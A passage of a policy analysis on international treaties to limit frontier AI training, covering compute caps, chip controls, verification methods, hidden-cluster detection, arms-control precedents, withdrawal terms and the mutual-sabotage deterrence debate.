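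A firm that moves only its legal home is in much the same position as a shipowner who changes flags, and the same remedy should work as long as its products have to enter a strict market. But unlike a ship, which must eventually come into port, a laboratory that uses its best model in-house need not send anything across a border, and a service sold over the internet is harder to stop than a tanker. Even tankers can avoid the system if they have other customers, as ships carrying sanctioned Russian oil have done by finding lax registries and buyers outside Europe.

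Moving a frontier laboratory abroad is harder than registering a ship under another flag because the laboratory needs a large supply of chips. Controls on that supply are therefore the most promising way to stop training from moving abroad, while rules on imports and market access mainly reduce what a firm can earn from a forbidden model. Rules on nationals help most with the slower problem of researchers taking their knowledge to other countries. An agreement that used only one of these tools would leave firms an obvious way to avoid it.

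### Two powers deciding for everyone

A system strong enough to stop firms from moving would also give the states that lead it a great deal of power over other states. Under the draft treaty, the governing council starts with only the United States and China, and each has a veto. An Indian university would need permission from an American and a Chinese inspector to train a model with slightly more than 10^22 FLOP, which takes 16 H100s about a week. The two governments could also limit the world's production of AI chips.

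Scher and colleagues reply that any agreement has to reflect where AI development takes place, and that the council could admit other countries with significant power or leverage. They also think a halt is unlikely to work without global enforcement, because if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

Plan A would give other countries more access to AI, but not necessarily more influence. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the race is concentrating power in the United States, with a few Chinese followers, and that this is "cold comfort" to a country such as India. Under Plan A, published research would help companies in more countries catch up. But Astral Codex Ten describes the other countries as observers with little real vote, who would accept the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. It adds that including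 them isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI.

The last claim is doubtful. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* argues that European and other middle powers could pool enough computing power to produce frontier models within a few years, although keeping up would probably take much more investment. They would have reason to try if the alternative was permanent dependence on two rivals. Not every country has chosen between those rivals, either. About two dozen have joined America's Pax Silica, and one of them, Kazakhstan, has also joined China's coalition, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

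A larger council would make the agreement fairer, but it would also slow decisions if every member had a veto. It might be better to let other countries help set the thresholds and hear appeals, while the United States and China kept the right to inspect each other. An exemption like the Montreal Protocol's would also help, since a country that obeyed the limits could keep its supply of chips without accepting the council's authority over everything else.

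### Limits on research

Under the draft treaty, teaching a class or publishing a paper could be an offence if it helped make general-purpose AI cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research and hope to keep the rules narrow. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, but that tens of millions of people may have some basic technical knowledge of AI. A rule might be enforceable against the companies' researchers and still discourage the much larger group from harmless work.

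The closest American precedent is the control of nuclear secrets, which can apply to a private citizen's own ideas from the moment they are written down. Courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI knowledge would be harder to control, because far more people work on AI and much of the relevant knowledge is already public.

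Plan A, by contrast, protects publication but would force companies to give up most of their trade secrets. It expects strong opposition from the leading laboratories. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to limit advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearances, because someone might otherwise publish an algorithm efficient enough to make superintelligence on modest hardware. One of the scenario's writers replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another commenter pointed out that if American and Chinese officials oversaw each other's secret research, each government would learn about any such algorithm and could run it without telling the other.

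### Algorithms that outgrow a compute cap

A cap on training compute weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run at the strict threshold of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 would achieve about as much as a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP did in August 2025, when they finished the draft's technical estimates. DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold has already lost much of its original safety margin.

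If the same trend continued, a model that now takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train would fall below the strict threshold in a little over five years. Small clusters would become a problem sooner. The draft leaves sixteen H100s unmonitored. Today they would need two years for a training run at the strict threshold, but after two years of progress they could get the same result in about 80 days.

Progress can also come suddenly. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. The draft's technical body could lower the thresholds for up to 30 days without waiting for the council's approval, but this would help only if somebody noticed the improvement in time.

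This is the best argument for limiting research as well as compute. If restrictions slowed the annual improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.3, the five-year period would become about 22 years. No one knows whether a ban could achieve that. It would have to stop companies, universities and hobbyists in every country where the work might continue, and deal with AI systems that can do some of the research.

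Limiting chips might slow algorithmic progress somewhat without restricting what people can publish, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. A commenter from Lightcone, an organisation that helped produce Plan A, proposed heavily restricting the supply of compute while letting algorithmic research continue, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Plan A instead lets compute grow and tries to slow algorithmic progress, because governments can guard a data centre more easily than an idea. The choice depends largely on how much algorithmic progress comes from large experiments rather than from a few people with good ideas and ordinary computers.

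## How could each side check that the other complies?

Each government would have to show the other that its declared data centres do only permitted work and that it has no large undeclared ones. The second task is harder, because inspectors can visit only the sites they know about.

Baker and colleagues further divide the work at declared sites into three checks. Inspectors need to know that an operator ran the jobs it reported, that those jobs followed the rules, and that they account for all of the site's computing. The third check is needed because an operator could report nine-tenths of its activity honestly and leave out the rest.

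A government that planned to cheat would look for the weakest check. Suppose inspectors had a 90% chance of catching misuse at a declared site but only a 10% chance of finding a hidden one. The government would build a hidden site and face a 10% risk of being caught, below the roughly 16% that was enough to deter cheating in the earlier two-state example. Better equipment at the declared sites would not raise the risk of being caught at a hidden one.

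### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that could cover all of these tasks alone if it worked fully, so inspectors would have a backup if another layer failed. The scheme applies to large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months.

| Layer | What it observes | Risk to secrets | Readiness |
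|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | The code and data a chip runs | High if the chip's security fails | Early versions exist, but strong states could probably break them |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | High without strict limits on what leaves the site | Needs new devices and, for the best versions, redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use, heat and electromagnetic signals | Low from the readings, higher when inspectors re-run a job | Sensors are simple, but the analysis is unfinished |
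| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to disclose | Moderate, if questions stay narrow | Could start soon |
| Staff interviews | Answers and inconsistencies between them | Moderate, if questions stay narrow | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Communications, computer networks and human sources | High, because spies need not stop at treaty matters | Already in use |

Features built into chips allow the most detailed checks. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could keep a signed record of each job, which inspectors could use to check that a model came from the code and data its developer declared. A second feature, confidential computing, lets two sides run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. A Chinese inspector could test an American model and learn only whether it passed, and the American developer would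 never see the test questions. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of this, and UK AISI has used some in a pilot with Anthropic and the privacy-software group OpenMined.

These features are only as trustworthy as the chips, which the rival may have designed. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws in finished hardware. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Replacing them all at that price would cost about $600 billion.

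Separate monitoring devices avoid that expense, because technicians could attach many of them to existing machines. A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips, and analysts check whether the sample matches the job the operator declared. Both sides would examine the tap's design, since each would fear that the other had hidden a spying tool in it. The 2026 conference paper *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording all of a cluster's data traffic as evidence of what the cluster did. Its method does not address undeclared clusters.

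Physical sensors reveal less and are easier to build. If a site's chips use more power or time than the declared jobs should need, the operator may be running something else. But the readings are imprecise. Suppose they leave 5% of the computing unexplained at a site with 100,000 H100s. At 40% of full speed, that 5% could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, which is 16 times the strict threshold in the MIRI draft treaty but less than 2% of a 10^27 FLOP cap. Sensors of that quality could therefore support a loose cap but not a strict one. Precise accounting might also need a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

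The other three layers depend on how hard it is to keep a large group quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one person does so is about 87% if 200 people know, but only 18% if 20 do. Automating AI research therefore weakens these layers, because a project run mostly by AI agents needs fewer people. Developers might train the agents to refuse work that breaks an international agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, calls this probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones.

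The layers of verification also make one another harder to evade. A state that tampered with chips or sensors would need engineers and technicians to do it, and any of them might reveal it. If three layers each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation and failed independently, the chance that at least one would expose it would be about 66%. But they probably wouldn't fail independently, because a small, loyal and closely watched team would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence all at once.

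### Counting chips and checking their use

Scher and Thiergart plan for a government that spends billions of dollars on AI and potentially billions more on evading inspection. Such a government could still use a method that commercial laboratories avoid because it adds 30% to their costs. They therefore want safeguards that make cheating several orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

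The two sides would start by counting chips. Each country would declare its AI data centres and keep a register of who owns each chip and where it is. Inspectors would visit, check the identities of a random sample of chips, and install cameras to make sure that none left. If 1% of 10,000 registered chips were missing, a random check of 300 would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one missing chip. New chips are easier to track than existing ones because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips.

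A register shows where the chips are, but not what they are running. Inspectors could check this by re-running part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust and comparing the results. This provides strong evidence, but it requires access to code that a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

Limits on the connections between chips would reveal much less. Operators would arrange chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. A group could still answer users' questions in text, but it could not exchange data quickly enough to join an efficient large training run. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them by camera without reading any code. But the limits would hinder some permitted uses, such as generating video, and new training methods that need less communication could make them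 obsolete.

A compromise is to let inspectors read the code once and measure the chips' power use during an approved job. After leaving, they would watch only for departures from that pattern.

| Method | Scher and Thiergart's estimate of the time needed |
|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips at declared sites | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of entrances and exits | Under 2 years |
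| Matching power use to approved jobs | Under 2 years |
| Secure processor added beside existing chips | 1 to 3 years |
| Remote checks of a chip's location | 2 to 4 years |
| New AI chips with stronger security | 2 to 5 years |

The methods that could start soonest need the most access. Two governments willing to admit inspectors could begin within a year, while two that insisted on remote checks would have to wait for technology that nobody has finished. Experts disagree about whether that technology is feasible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that estimates for hardware-based verification between states ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

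Verification research has received little money relative to the stakes. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in 2024 grants for work on secure devices that would sit beside AI chips, with another $2–10 million expected in 2025 for related hardware. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still described the main methods for monitoring known chips as proposals without final designs.

### How long a hidden cluster would need

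Suppose a state hid 10,000 H100s, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^23 a day. It would reach a training threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days.

| Hidden H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
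| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |

A faster, less precise number format could halve these times.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements or for verifying them. Four cap training compute, at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The cluster of 10,000 chips could exceed the lowest cap in three days but would need almost eight years to exceed the highest. A lower cap gives a wider safety margin only if inspectors can find much smaller clusters, which is one of the better arguments for setting a cap somewhat higher than caution alone would suggest.

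Ten thousand chips could also go untracked. That is only about 1.5% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number that smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

### Finding undeclared chips

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. An inventory that covered 99% of these chips would still miss about 200,000, enough for 20 clusters of the size in the example.

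Satellites can help find the largest sites. A facility with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. They conclude that outsiders could find most sites of 10,000 chips or more if nobody tried to hide them, but they do not rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

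Electricity records may reveal much smaller clusters, according to Parshall's *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026). Sixteen H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use far less power at night, so such a steady load on its own meter would stand out. Using meter data from the Caltech campus, Parshall calculated that the jump in load when a cluster of this size switched on would be five to seven times the background noise, even during the day. An electricity company has also found hidden loads of roughly this size in practice. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, at sites that each used roughly as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The company found the sites by comparing readings from different points on its network, and cut the theft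 by more than 80%.

A cluster inside a larger business is harder to see, so inspectors would have to visit some sites at random. Parshall estimates that completing a run of 10^26 FLOP in two years would take about 130 clusters of 16 chips, and that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to conceal such a cluster. Each random visit would have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding one. After 5,300 visits, inspectors would have about a 95% chance of having found at least one. Over two years, that is fewer than 3,000 visits a year, whereas the American workplace-safety agency makes about 30,000.

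Smaller runs are much harder to catch this way. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 13 such clusters, so the number of visits needed rises to about 24,000 a year, or 40,000 on less favourable assumptions. If only one of the 235,000 sites held a cluster, inspectors would have to visit 95% of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. Random inspection works best against the large runs that would worry a rival most, but it can't enforce a very low cap.

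Parshall is much more hopeful about detecting small clusters than Koopmanschap and Barten are, mainly because Parshall's calculations assume that inspectors can trust the country's electricity meters. The calculations also leave out power that a site generates off the grid. The American government could get trustworthy readings at home. But in China, American inspectors would depend on readings from Chinese utilities unless they could install their own meters, and Chinese inspectors in the United States would have the same problem.

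The search for missing chips might not have to last forever. If the two countries tracked every new chip from the factory, no more could disappear, and inspectors would mainly have to find those already missing when the agreement began.

### Missiles, uranium and training runs

Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Washington and Moscow signed in 1987, as the precedent for verifying limits on a complex technology. The treaty abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, with inspectors from the other side watching. Inspectors could also visit declared bases at short notice, and each country stationed a permanent team outside one of the other's missile plants.

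The treaty was unusually easy to check. It banned a whole class of missile, so finding a single one proved a violation. Missiles are also large, and only a few factories could make them. Inspectors still had one problem that resembles the AI case. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk made a permitted missile, the SS-25, with a stage that looked like part of the banned SS-20. The Americans installed an X-ray machine at the gate to tell the two missiles apart. What it could show was limited, so that inspectors could check for the banned missile without learning much about the permitted one.

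Inspections began in July 1988, a month after the treaty took effect. But talks had started in 1981, following two decades of satellite monitoring and earlier arms agreements. The United States and China have no comparable history of inspecting each other's weapons. The American–Russian practice is also fading. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, 2026).

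The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces a problem more like AI's, because uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb. Governments declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and compare buildings with their plans. This works well at declared sites. But after the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was regularly visiting its declared facilities. In 1997, 40 years after the agency was founded, its members responded with a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gave inspectors wider access and let them test for traces of nuclear material in more places. Governments can still decline to sign it. Baker and colleagues add that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

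The physical properties of nuclear material also make inspection easier. Inspectors can wipe a surface and find particles of enriched uranium years after someone removed the rest. A finished AI training run, by contrast, leaves chips that look the same as before and a file that its owner can copy or delete. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount doesn't fall each year, whereas the compute needed for a given AI ability does.

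The most basic difference from missiles is that a forbidden training run is an activity, not an object, so finding the chips does not prove a violation. Shaw and colleagues cite research showing that restraint is harder when military and civilian uses are difficult to distinguish and a technology is used throughout the economy. Chemical weapons may be a better comparison than missiles. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses controls on precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons, as a model for controlling chips. Many precursors also have ordinary industrial uses, so inspectors have to track where they go and what factories make with them.

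### Better algorithms and scattered training

Algorithmic progress shortens the time that inspectors have. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a result that now takes the hidden cluster of 10,000 chips 289 days will take 32 days two years from now. Scher and Thiergart also cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year in the work chips do per watt. Together, the two trends would cut the power needed for a given result by a factor of about 23 in two years. A project that needs a 10-megawatt site today would then need less than half a megawatt, which is too little for satellites to pick out.

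An agreement might slow both trends. Parshall uses an estimate that algorithms would improve by 50% a year under restrictions like those in the MIRI draft. At that rate, after two years the hidden run would still take about 130 days. But the 50% estimate is little more than an informed guess.

Baker and colleagues accept that inspectors probably can't indefinitely prevent a given ability from spreading. They propose a more modest and realistic goal than a permanent ban. Verification would let governments watch the most advanced systems, so that they can understand new dangers and prepare defences before many others can build the same thing.

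Distributed training spreads one run across many sites, which makes each site harder to find. Twenty data centres with 5,000 chips each could do the work of one with 100,000. Scher and Thiergart suppose that this might cost 30% more, which a determined government could afford. This possibility is their main reason for tracking chips rather than looking for suspicious buildings. But the project as a whole may still be found, because every extra site needs electricity, maintenance and people who might talk. Random inspections are also more productive when there are more sites, according to Parshall's figures.

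More capable AI could change all these assessments. Scher and Thiergart note that security planners treat an attack by about 1,000 people working for years as the most serious kind. A government with AI systems as good as human experts might use the equivalent of 100,000 people. AI could also help inspectors, for example by comparing satellite images or looking for discrepancies in purchase records. It is hard to say whether attackers or inspectors would gain more, but inspectors would be at a disadvantage wherever they relied on hardware that takes years to replace.

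### Protecting secrets from inspectors

For a company, and probably for its government, a check that exposed the company's models to a rival state would be worse than no check. Under most proposals, therefore, a lot of information would enter a secure place and very little would leave. In one version, inspectors would supply and guard the computers that re-run a developer's work, while the developer's government would control what left the building. The only output might be a pass or a fail. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together. It also warns that the confidential computing features in today's chips are probably not secure against every state.

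If machines can't protect the secrets, governments could restrict the inspectors instead. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who read code might have to live at the site for a time, with limited contact with home. What they learned could be out of date within months or a couple of years. Baker and colleagues consider using AI agents as auditors, since an operator could erase an agent's memory afterwards, but they doubt agents are reliable enough yet.

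If an inspector receives only a pass or a fail, to protect secrets, they can't easily follow up a suspicion. Plan A's requirement to publish research would avoid much of this problem, and companies would lose their secrets to everyone at once rather than to one rival.

The locations of data centres are also sensitive, because an attacker could use a list of them to choose targets. The Cold War precedent is reassuring, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were and neither used the information to attack.

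### Judging ambiguous evidence

Most alarms would probably be false. Suppose inspectors screen 10,000 sites, five of which contain hidden clusters, using a test that detects 90% of the hidden clusters and wrongly flags 1% of the other sites. The test would produce about 100 false alarms and four or five correct ones, so roughly 96% of the alarms would be false. Someone would have to decide which alarms to pursue, and a government that treated every alarm as proof of cheating would soon destroy the agreement.

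Baker and colleagues recommend a gradual response to a suspected violation. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site, then demand closer monitoring there or a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips. An honest government can usually explain a faulty meter at the first step, but a dishonest one can use the same steps to delay. The hidden cluster in the example needs only 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the procedure would need deadlines shorter than the training run it was meant to catch.

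Rules about what a model can do would leave even more to judgement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards. No test of whether an AI system is dangerous is as widely accepted, so two honest experts could examine the same model and disagree about whether it broke the rules. A cap on training compute avoids this disagreement, although compute is a cruder measure of danger.

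People can also misread evidence because they want a particular answer. Officials who negotiated an agreement may be slow to admit that it is failing, and those who opposed it may see cheating where there is none. The AI Futures Project's account of how its Plan A could fail includes regulators who defer too much to companies and leaders who underestimate risks because they want to succeed. An independent agency would attract less suspicion of spying for a rival, but it would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services.

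The INF Treaty shows how long such a dispute can last. Its inspections ended in 2001. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, based on its own intelligence. Russia denied it and later said the missile's range was just under the limit. The treaty's joint commission for such disputes met in 2016 and 2017 but did not settle the matter. For years Washington released few details, partly to protect its sources, so other governments had to decide how far to trust an accusation they could not check.

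## What happens if a state cheats, leaves or never joins?

A state that wants forbidden AI can cheat in secret, withdraw openly or stay out from the start. Breakout is a rapid move to a forbidden capability by a state that breaks or leaves an agreement. An agreement is stable only if the other states can respond before breakout gains a state enough to be worth attempting. Detecting a violation achieves little if the violator already has the model it wanted.

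### How long the others have to respond

Suppose a cheating state needs 12 months to build a model that would give it a decisive advantage. Inspectors take four months to notice, governments take two more to agree on what the evidence means, and their response takes another five to work. That stops the state with a month to spare. But if better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed by two-thirds each year, a state that cheats a year later will need only four months with the same chips, and the response will take effect seven months too late.

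*Agreements Have a Clock* makes a similar calculation. It takes the time a trailing state would need to catch up by cheating, subtracts the delay in putting a response into effect, and finds that the time left shrinks as compute grows. If a cheating leader would gain a decisive advantage from 12 months of full-speed progress, and that period also shrinks, the deadline comes even sooner.

The speed of a breakout also depends on how many chips the agreement lets each side keep. A state with a million H100s serving customers could switch them to training and, at 40% of full speed, reach 10^27 FLOP in about 29 days. The hidden cluster of 10,000 described earlier would need almost eight years. A limit on training alone therefore allows a fast breakout. Limiting chips slows it, but also leaves less computing power for the AI services people already use.

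### Leaving with notice

Most treaties let their members leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compared the exit terms of several arms-control and environmental agreements. These terms mainly set out how a state can leave before the agreement has achieved its purpose. None of the agreements lists conditions under which it would end because that purpose had been achieved.

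| Agreement | Notice for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 3 months | Nobody has left |
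| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on ozone, 1985 and 1987 | 1 year, after the first 4 years | Nobody has left |
| START nuclear treaty, 1991 | 6 months | Later treaties replaced it |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | 1 year, after the first 3 years | The United States has left twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 12 months | Nobody has left |

Finke recommends a four-month notice period for leaving an AI agreement. Finke considers a case in which a country outside the agreement that used to be far behind gets enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and begins to build a data centre for them. Members need to be free to train again before that country overtakes them. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest completed frontier facility, which took only about four months to build, rather than the fastest planned data centre of about a gigawatt,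 which would take 12. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements, so most of them require more warning.

Four months' notice is less reassuring if the departing member is the danger. It may already have the chips, and it could spend the notice period preparing its code and data, then pass 10^27 FLOP a month later. The other members could also use that time to prepare, but only if they had kept enough staff and machines. A short notice period helps protect members against an outsider but leaves them less protected against one another.

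For this figure, Finke also assumes that members can neither control nor predict an outsider's supply of chips. If they could, they would need a quick exit less. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

### North Korea left, and the Soviet Union stayed

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and built plutonium facilities while a member. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993, after a dispute with inspectors, and suspended the decision in June, a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, citing American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and claimed it needed only one more day's notice. Many governments still don't recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

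The other countries knew what North Korea was doing and had almost four years between that withdrawal and the test, but they still failed to stop it. A state that left an AI agreement with a large stock of chips might need only weeks, so the members would have to agree on their response before any state gave notice that it was leaving.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, in 1972 and ran a huge secret weapons programme while still a member. When anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. The programme had employed tens of thousands of people, which is a reason not to expect much from whistleblowers in a closed state.

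American sceptics draw on this history. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defence think tank, argues that China wants arms control on AI because it intends to cheat. The institute expects that the law would make American firms comply, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese firms did not. It says the same thing happened with Soviet nuclear arms control. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but opposes enforceable limits, citing the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention as warnings.

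The two legal systems do differ, and an agreement that relied on each government to police its own firms would favour the less honest government. But the Soviet Union also destroyed its intermediate-range missiles while American inspectors watched, so its record supports insisting on inspections more than refusing any agreement.

### Responding to a violation

The mildest response is for the other side to suspend its own obligations. Russia suspended New START in 2023, accusing the United States of not complying. Suspension stops a cheating state from gaining ground while its rival holds back, but it also restarts the race.

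Members could instead punish the violator. Scher and colleagues list economic sanctions, visa bans and the chip controls already in their agreement. These measures work slowly, and the United States or China could withstand them for longer than a training run takes. Finke expects a violation to hurt a state mainly by damaging its reputation. That damage matters most if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries without it.

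A faster method would give each side a key that the other's chips need to run. Either government could then stop the other's AI development by withholding its key. Finke hopes for such a system but does not assume that one will exist.

The remaining option is sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating forms of it, from cyberattacks, through secretly corrupting a rival's model, to destroying data centres or chip factories. States have sabotaged dangerous projects before. The Allies attacked the nuclear programme of Nazi Germany, which never got a bomb. The United States and Israel used cyberattacks against Iran's programme, and the United States also tried cyber sabotage against the programme of North Korea, which did get a bomb.

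### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy around this threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Because each state would expect this, none would have much reason to try.

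The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why that logic doesn't apply to AI. In a nuclear standoff, striking first is worthwhile only if πV is greater than (1 − π)D + I, where V is the value of winning, π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can use them, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the attacker's other losses from striking. If D is 100 and I is 10, a state with a 90% chance of disarming its enemy will attack if victory is worth more than about 22. With a 10% chance, victory would have to be worth more than 1,000.

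Retaliation offers no such protection in a race to AGI. The state that is behind can't safely wait, because a leader that succeeded would dominate it completely, and a leader that lost control would ruin both countries.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM never depended on retaliation, because the attack comes before the rival has finished. The attacker therefore has to recognise the project, reach it and do enough damage, all before the project succeeds.

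Hendrycks and Khoja think states can do this. Intelligence agencies already spy on their rivals, and most AI laboratories have weak security. The largest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. To make its threats clearer, each government would tell its rival which activities would provoke sabotage and how its response would escalate. The main activity to provoke sabotage would be fully automated AI research, which Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion.

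Critics doubt that a rival would recognise the danger in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that MAIM's inventors underestimate how hard it is to observe another country's progress. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because everybody knows what a nuclear attack is. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that MAIM assumes there is a stage of AI progress which outsiders can both detect and interrupt before it leads to superintelligence. David Abecassis of MIRI worries that a recursion might take only days or weeks.

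Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections expect a recursion to take months to years, and that transparency would let states draw lines at earlier stages. They add that a vague threat can still work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat. But a government knows when it has shut down another country's power grid, while a recursion may have no clear starting day because AI research is being automated gradually.

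Other critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND observe that a state which gives up its AI project loses about as much as a state whose project gets sabotaged, so it may as well go ahead with it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still be useful, because a determined state would have to spend money protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable case for using MAIM to slow a rival, but in making it they concede that the threat might not stop one.

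An attack might not delay a country for long either. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year and an attack destroys 90% of it. If factories kept delivering, the country would be back to its original stock in about 11 months. The attacker could bomb the factories as well, but most of them are in Taiwan, and bombing them would mean a much larger war.

The threat could also become more dangerous over time. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better surveillance and security may make covert sabotage impossible, leaving states with only missiles to threaten each other. Rehman and colleagues fear that a government might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that risk but blame the race to superintelligence, which they argue would tempt states to attack with or without MAIM.

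Attacks on data centres have already happened. Jason Rathje, a former Pentagon official, pointed to Iran's bombing of data centres in the Middle East, according to AlterNet's *Ex-Pentagon official warns of national security risks from industry Trump won't regulate*. According to the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS suggested striking Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching AGI first. Because China has nuclear weapons, this would be far riskier than Iran's attacks on its neighbours.

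MAIM works better as a support for an agreement than as a substitute. In its simplest form it needs no treaty, because states can spy on and threaten each other without one. But Hendrycks and Khoja say its more stable forms include verification and enforcement, and they describe its tools as scaffolding for enforceable agreements. An agreement would also let each side know what the other considered a violation. Without one, a government would have to rely on its own spies' reading of an ambiguous project when deciding whether to attack.

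### Plan A's vulnerable data centres

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a slowdown until 2040, would let both countries keep building data centres. If the deal collapsed, they would resume the race with far more compute than they had when they stopped, and AI could advance much faster than before.

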